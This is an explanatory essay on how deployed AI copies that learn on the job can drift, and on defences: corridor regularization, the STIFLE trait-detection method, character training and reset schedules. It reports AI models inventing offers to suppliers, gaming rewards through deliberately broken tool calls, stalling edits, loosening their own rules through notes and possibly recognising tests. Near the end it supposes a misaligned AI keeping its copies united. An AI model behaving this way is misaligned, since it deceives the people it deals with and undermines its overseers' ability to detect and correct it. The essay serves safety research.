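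Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably transmit misalignment to their student models, so their results don't show whether liminal training would stop it. Liu and colleagues used a malicious teacher and compared a KL penalty with a more targeted method, corridor regularization.

### Blocking movement toward one trait

Corridor regularization limits how far the student can move toward or away from a trait that the developer has named. Before training, the developer collects questions with fixed answers, some typical of the trait and some neutral. It measures how the original model's log-probabilities for those answers change when an instruction evokes the trait, and uses this to choose weights w that summarize the change in one number. The student's movement during training is then

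c = w · (student's log-probabilities − original model's log-probabilities)

and training minimizes

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + λ × [max(0, c − h)² + max(0, −h − c)²]

Here h is half the width of the corridor, based on how much the original model's results vary between questions. If h is 0.2, the penalty is zero when c is 0.1 and λ × 0.09 when c is 0.5. The student can change freely in every other respect.

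The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B students of a malicious teacher. The task was to reproduce number sequences.

| Training method | Malicious responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.55% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% | 87.6% |
| Corridor regularization | 6.45% | 99.9% |

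Liu and colleagues' KL penalty could suppress the misalignment, but doing so lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while the corridor caused no measurable loss. On Llama, however, the corridor lowered accuracy by about 4 points in the animal-preference runs. Accuracy here means reproducing numbers, so these figures don't measure how much either penalty would hinder a master that is learning to negotiate.

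Corridors can be combined to target more than one trait. When a teacher model both favored owls and was malicious, using two corridors together reduced malicious answers from 43% to zero and owl answers from 21% to 1.7%. But the developer has to think of each trait beforehand, and it is unclear whether the method would work with many traits.

It is also unclear how much the exact direction matters. As a check, Liu and colleagues shuffled the animal labels on their questions, which should have produced the wrong direction. The resulting corridor still cut the owl preference from 15.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the correct one. A rough description of a trait may therefore be enough, or the penalty may work partly by restricting any change in how the student answers questions about animals.

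For the hospitals' copy, the developer could write questions about whether to invent a rival's offer. It would need different questions to test the result, because a student trained to stay inside the corridor will look good on the questions used in that training.

### Finding traits nobody named

After a trial run, the developer can search the weight changes themselves for a trait it didn't think of. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, and train a separate student on each. Different tasks need different skills, but a hidden trait should change every student in much the same way. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the most consistent change:

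estimated trait direction = S⁻¹ Δ̄, rescaled to length 1

Δ̄ is the students' average weight change, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how their changes vary across datasets. If the trait and a skill vary independently, the calculation roughly divides each one's average change by its variance. Suppose the skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 4, and the trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The results are 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait stands out despite its much smaller average change.

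Egan and colleagues used ten kinds of data, including number lists, code, mathematical reasoning and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine students and tested it on the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of it removed the animal preference with almost no harm to the student's task performance. To identify the trait, they subtracted far more, which pushed the student so far the other way that it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. When they subtracted even more, its answers stopped making sense.

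STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to work out what the direction does. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B with small adapters, and they left traits that appear only in certain situations to future work.

The method also assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks, which might not hold for the hospitals' copy. Egan and colleagues think this assumption is unlikely to fail for the traits that concern them, but the copy does get better prices by inventing offers. If the developer used only negotiation data, STIFLE could fail to separate dishonesty from skill. Adding the copy's spreadsheets and summaries should help, as long as they carry the trait at all.

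*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that some traits are much easier to detect than others. In the setting tested, its detector was nearly perfect for traits carried by the layer that turns a model's internal activity into words, and the developer could repair that layer afterwards. The main remaining risk is behaviour that depends on the situation and arises deeper in the network, such as a copy lying only to suppliers.

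### Renewing the master's character

These methods are all meant to keep unwanted traits out, but the developer can also reinforce the traits it wants before each release. This is worth doing even if the teacher had no bad traits because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a model has no separate safety weights that further training leaves unchanged.

Character training shapes a model's apparent values and manner. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version:

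1. People write about ten statements in the first person that describe the character.
2. A teacher model answers prompts with these statements in its context, and the student answers without them. Training makes the student prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
3. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them.

The researchers trained three small models to take on 11 different characters, with little or no loss on common benchmarks. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters set only by an instruction. However, the researchers started with ordinary released models and didn't test whether repeating the training would remove a trait that a student model had just picked up. Their teacher model also came from a different company. A developer would do better to use its own tested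 master as the teacher, because the master should have fewer unknown traits to pass on.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor frequently updates its model. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, checks the result on a set of evaluations and releases it. Character training could fit between the update and the evaluations, but the account doesn't mention any.

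It does show why such a step might be useful. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system threw those examples away instead of penalizing them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards. Character training might make such habits less likely, but it would be a poor substitute for removing the incentive. A negotiator might also learn to describe itself as honest while still inventing offers, so the developer has to test what it does.

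### A worked update

Suppose the developer wants to add hospital purchasing and bank software maintenance to its master. It could proceed as follows:

1. Save the current master with its test results, and back up every copy's files.
2. Distill each specialist into a throwaway student and question the student at several checkpoints.
3. Delete visible misconduct from the training data, leave facts such as LEDGER7's format in the bank's own notes, and run SALVE on what remains.
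4. Train a candidate master with an early KL penalty toward the current one, and add a corridor for dishonesty toward suppliers.
5. Use STIFLE to look for unnamed traits in trial students.
6. Repeat the master's character training on the candidate.
7. Compare the candidate with the current master, and release it to a few firms if it passes.

The comparison needs a third model, which the developer trains for just as long on the current master's own answers to the same prompts. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that even neutral training data shifted a model's animal preferences, especially those that were already strong. Without the third model, the developer might blame a specialist for a change that any training would have caused.

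For skills, *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) proposes releasing a new version only if it beats the old one on data held back from training. The paper applies this rule to written guidance for a forecasting model, not to weights. One update improved forecasts of search trends but slightly worsened those for commodities and currencies. Using the new guidance only for search trends gave the best result. The developer could likewise give the new master only to the trades where it does better.

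The candidate should do no worse than the current master on tests of honesty, permissions and refusals, however much its skills have improved. These tests need to be large to catch rare failures. If the candidate invents an offer in 1% of supplier conversations, a test of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of containing no invented offers (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). If the rate is 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations to be equally sure of seeing one. Even at that lower rate, copies holding 10,000 negotiations a day would invent about ten offers daily.

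Releasing the candidate to a few firms first gives the developer a chance to catch what the tests miss. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was avoiding edits. If something goes wrong, the developer can return to the saved master. The developer should then also restore the backed-up files or check what the new copies have written since, because their notes could pass drift on to the old master's copies. *Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that learn after release, likewise calls for version control and regression testing (checking that old abilities still work) whenever learning changes a model's weights.

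Renewed character training has the weakest evidence of these steps. The other methods for finding or blocking traits have at least worked on traits that researchers planted, though mostly in small models with one teacher. Character training has changed models' characters, but none of these experiments tested whether it removes a trait that came from a specialist, or whether the new skills survive. The developer could test this fairly cheaply by distilling a known trait and a new skill into a small student, then measuring both before and after repeating the character training.

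## How often to reset: weighing experience against drift

If a developer resets its copies too often, they have to keep relearning the same lessons, but if it waits too long, more drift builds up. A simple model shows this tradeoff, though all its numbers are invented because nobody has measured how quickly drift does harm in a real job.

### A model of the best interval

Suppose a fresh copy produces 100 units of work a day. Experience raises this quickly at first and then more slowly, so that on day t the copy produces an extra

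g(1 − e^(−t/k))

Here g is the most that experience can add, and k is the number of days the copy needs to reach about 63% of it. Drift does harm worth h × t on day t. The developer resets the copy every T days and wipes its files, so both the experience and the drift go back to zero. Averaged over the T days,

net value per day = g[1 − (k/T)(1 − e^(−T/k))] − hT/2

The table uses g = 25, k = 10 days and h = 0.5.

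| Days between resets | Average extra output | Average harm | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 14.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 28 | 16.6 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 18.9 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 90 | 22.2 | 22.5 | −0.3 |
| 180 | 23.6 | 45.0 | −21.4 |

The best interval is between 27 and 28 days, but any interval from 20 to 40 days is nearly as good. Waiting six months between resets is much worse than resetting every other day.

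The best time to reset is when the copy's daily net value has fallen to its average since the last reset. Here that happens when the copy adds about 23.4 units a day and does 13.8 units of harm, for a net of 9.6. It is still more useful than a fresh copy then, and would be until about day 50. The developer should reset it anyway, because a new cycle will average more net value per day than continuing this one.

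The best reset interval depends on h, the number developers know least about. They can estimate g and k by running agents with and without their experience, as the benchmarks do. If h were ten times smaller, the best interval would be about 100 days. If h were 2.5 or more, harm would grow at least as fast as skill from the first day, and the copy should never learn on the job.

### When the files survive the reset

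Now suppose the developer keeps the copy's files, and they carry a share r of the experience through each reset. The copy has to relearn only the rest:

net value per day = rg + (1 − r)g[1 − (k/T)(1 − e^(−T/k))] − hT/2

If the files carry half of the experience, the best interval falls to about 15 days and the net value rises to 14.8. At the start of each cycle, the copy relearns the missing experience at a rate of (1 − r)g/k per day, while harm grows by h per day. Once (1 − r)g/k is no more than h, running the copy for longer never raises the net value, so the best policy is to reset as often as possible. With these numbers, that happens when r reaches 0.8, and resetting as often as possible then brings the net value close to 20.

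Each reset takes some time, since the new copy at least has to read the files. If this loses 2 units of work, the best interval at r = 0.8 is about five days. Even then, the net value is about twice what the developer could get by wiping the files and resetting at the best interval for that approach. Improving the notes may therefore be a better use of a developer's time than fine-tuning the schedule.

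In the model, the files always hold 80% of the experience. In practice, that share could fall, because facts change and a copy that lasts five days can't discover something that takes two months of work to notice. A developer could let a few copies run for much longer to keep the files up to date, and check what they write before the short-lived copies use it.

### Where the model breaks

The files may carry drift as well as experience, as they did when agents wrote notes that loosened their own rules. Suppose a fifth of the drift gets into the files and stays there. Harm then grows by 0.1 units a day no matter how often the developer resets the weights, and after 200 days it cancels the 20 units the files were worth. The files therefore need their own schedule for checking and wiping.

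Harm may also start suddenly, as it did when the simulated customer-service agent began giving improper refunds. The model can handle some such cases. If a copy has a 0.5% chance each day of starting to do 100 units of harm a day, its expected harm on day t is about 0.5t, the same as before. But the developer would see no harm in about 87% of 28-day cycles (0.995^28) and large losses in the others, so a few months without harm would be weak evidence that the schedule was safe.

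When the harm is a single irreversible act, such as a large fraudulent payment, resets help only if an old copy is more likely to commit it than a fresh one.

The model also follows only one copy at a time. If a thousand copies all drift the same way, they could do much more than a thousand times the harm of one, because none of them would object. Staggering the resets helps the developer spot shared drift. On a 28-day schedule, the developer would replace about 36 of its thousand copies each day, and could always compare fresh copies with four-week-old ones doing the same job. But staggering also lets old copies pass messages to new ones.

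### Resetting when something looks wrong

A fixed schedule resets a copy regardless of how it is behaving. The most direct experiments on this use image classifiers that keep adjusting their weights to the pictures they receive, for instance as the weather in the pictures changes from fog to rain. The classifiers train on their own predictions because they have no correct labels, so their mistakes can compound.

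Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such classifiers on sequences of 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually. All but one of the existing methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps let a classifier benefit from adapting without this decline. At medium difficulty, a classifier that never adapted got 17.3% of images right, one that adapted without resets got 1.1%, and one that adapted in much the same way but with resets got 38.9%.

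*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes, however, that accuracy drops sharply after each full reset on a fixed schedule, and that a single interval is unlikely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) built a system that resets only when its predictions become more concentrated in a few categories than usual, because a failing classifier starts putting nearly every image into the same few. The system restores only the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and restores more of them when the predictions are more concentrated. It also pulls weights that mattered for earlier images back toward their learned values.

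On the hardest test, the classifier got 22.2% right with selective resets, compared with 15.4% with scheduled full resets and 12.5% with no resets. The difference was clearest when Lim and colleagues showed the classifiers the same four distortions 20 times. With scheduled full resets, accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last, so the classifier had kept almost nothing from earlier passes. With selective resets, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

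Both the timing of resets and the choice of layers to reset affected accuracy. In a separate comparison, average accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.9% when Lim and colleagues returned to fixed intervals, and to 35.4% when they returned to resetting every layer. False alarms did little harm in one test, where a more sensitive trigger caused more unnecessary resets but still improved accuracy. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, tried other warning signs, including one based on KL divergence, and gained 2 to 3 percentage points over the fixed schedule.

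A language-model developer could use the same idea but would need a different warning sign. A collapsing classifier repeats the same few answers, while a negotiator that has learned to lie may sound normal. The developer could track the copy's results on honesty tests, or measure how far its probabilities have moved from the master's in supplier conversations. A copy that recognizes the tests might not trigger a reset, so it would be sensible to keep scheduled resets too. Partial resets may be harder to adopt than the trigger, because it is unclear which layers a developer would restore to remove dishonesty.

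### The case for staying with text

How often developers reset copies will depend partly on whether the copies learn through weight updates or through context and memory. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, because training a model on a day's work usually either causes forgetting or changes very little, as the day contains so little useful data. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to aeroplanes, which engineers built with powerful engines and fixed wings without first working out how to fly by flapping.

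Business customers may prefer text too. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that the practical race is to make learning easy to inspect, easy to reverse, and safe enough for a business to rely on. It lists customer support as one of the clearest early markets, because the work is repetitive and people often correct it. Such jobs probably have a high r, so frequent resets would do little harm. A firm can also take its text notes to another AI company, which it usually can't do with weights it doesn't own.

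The strongest case for changing weights concerns new fields of research. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that understanding has to be in the weights. He imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. Almost every sentence in them connects one unfamiliar idea to another. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because it would generate every word with the same weights, and its own notes would be as confusing to it as the textbooks. A student would also be lost at first, but several weeks of study would change her brain.

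A commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to the way it reads, and that training could teach it to do this well. Nobody had run the experiment when they debated it. Patel has since suggested a similar test of how quickly an AI trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

Recent results suggest that fewer kinds of research need new weights than one might have thought. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours and has solved hundreds of other important problems. He grants that there is little evidence so far of AI finding whole new fields of mathematics. But he thinks AI research depends mostly on persistence and the ability to combine existing ideas, and that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. If he is right, developers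 could automate much of their own research without solving Byrnes's problem.

### Learning freely inside the company

A company that does want weight updates could confine them to one system kept in its own buildings. That system would learn freely while working on the hardest research, and the company would release a frozen snapshot of it after each full round of safety tests. Each snapshot would learn on the job only through text until the next one replaced it, so every release would reset customers' copies to a newer master.

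This arrangement seems plausible because it lets a company benefit from weight updates without selling an untested model. But it also moves the danger inside the company, where a drifted copy that helps train the next master could do far more damage than one that overcharges a hospital. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company would therefore have reason to reset its internal copies more often than its customers', even though the internal copies' experience may be worth more.

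How long a company can wait between snapshots depends on its rivals. In his Dwarkesh Podcast predictions of August 2026, Patel expects companies whose models learn mainly from use to release their best models sooner. A company that tests for four months loses four months of learning from customers, and a competitor with a weaker model could use that time to catch up. Patel also expects the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model attracts the most useful work and learns from it.

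### Training a model for each customer

Patel expects customers to eventually get models that improve from one session to the next. This would make it hard for a firm to leave its AI provider, since switching would be like replacing an employee who knows the business with a new one. The provider could then charge much more. Firms will foresee this, but Patel thinks many will accept it rather than give up the improvement.

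He also predicts that AI companies will offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions, and may refuse their best models to those who don't. Pooling the separately trained versions into the main model would be technically harder, but he expects companies to manage it. These incentives all discourage frequent resets. If a provider wiped a firm's model every month, the firm would also lose the accumulated training that kept it from switching providers.

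Patel concludes that governments shouldn't lock in safety rules now, because they can't know what kind of system they will be regulating. Rules built around a single test before release would indeed fit such models badly. But requiring every company to keep a tested master, and to be able to return to it, would make sense under any of these arrangements.

Open-weight models add to the pressure to reset less often. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* describes firms adapting such models with their own data, because the results are smaller, cheaper to run and better at tasks related to that data. Any firm with the skill to do this can let its model keep learning indefinitely, and no AI company can force a reset. If these models became clearly better at some jobs than frozen ones with notes, the leading companies would find it hard not to do the same.

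The most likely outcome may be a mixture of notes for most routine jobs and removable adapters for large firms whose skills are hard to write down.

### Shared goals among copies

Frequent resets keep a thousand copies close to one set of goals, but they slow the copies' learning. In the model, copies that start from scratch every 28 days get only about two thirds of the value that experience could add. Copies that keep learning separately would get nearly all of it but become less alike. Patel expects different experience to make AI systems in general more varied. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all trained on similar data.

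Updating the master from its copies can make the master's own values drift, even though it seems to give the copies shared goals and let them learn quickly from one another's experience. Suppose there are a thousand copies, and each month every copy's values shift by 1 unit in a random direction and by 0.1 units in a direction they all share. The developer then averages the copies at the end of each month to make the new master. The random shifts mostly cancel, so after two years they have moved the master by only about 0.15 units, while the shared shift has moved it by 2.4.

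A developer that only compared the copies with one another would miss any drift they all shared, so it has to compare them with the first master. Distilling the copies into the master wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since hidden traits can pass through training data that looks harmless.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects profits and losses to act as an outside check on a large AI firm whose internal plans have lost touch with reality. That check would work for skills, because a firm whose copies got worse at their jobs would lose money. But it could make drift worse if dishonest negotiators earn more. The master's goals therefore need a different outside check, such as a fixed set of honesty tests that the copies never train on.

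Good external memory would also let a misaligned AI reset its own copies often to keep them united, with little loss of learning, so they could share both a goal and most of their experience. The developer's advantage is that it chooses the master and can read the notes. It could also have copies of a second, separately trained master check the work of the first master's copies, so that a fault in one master wouldn't automatically be present in every copy.
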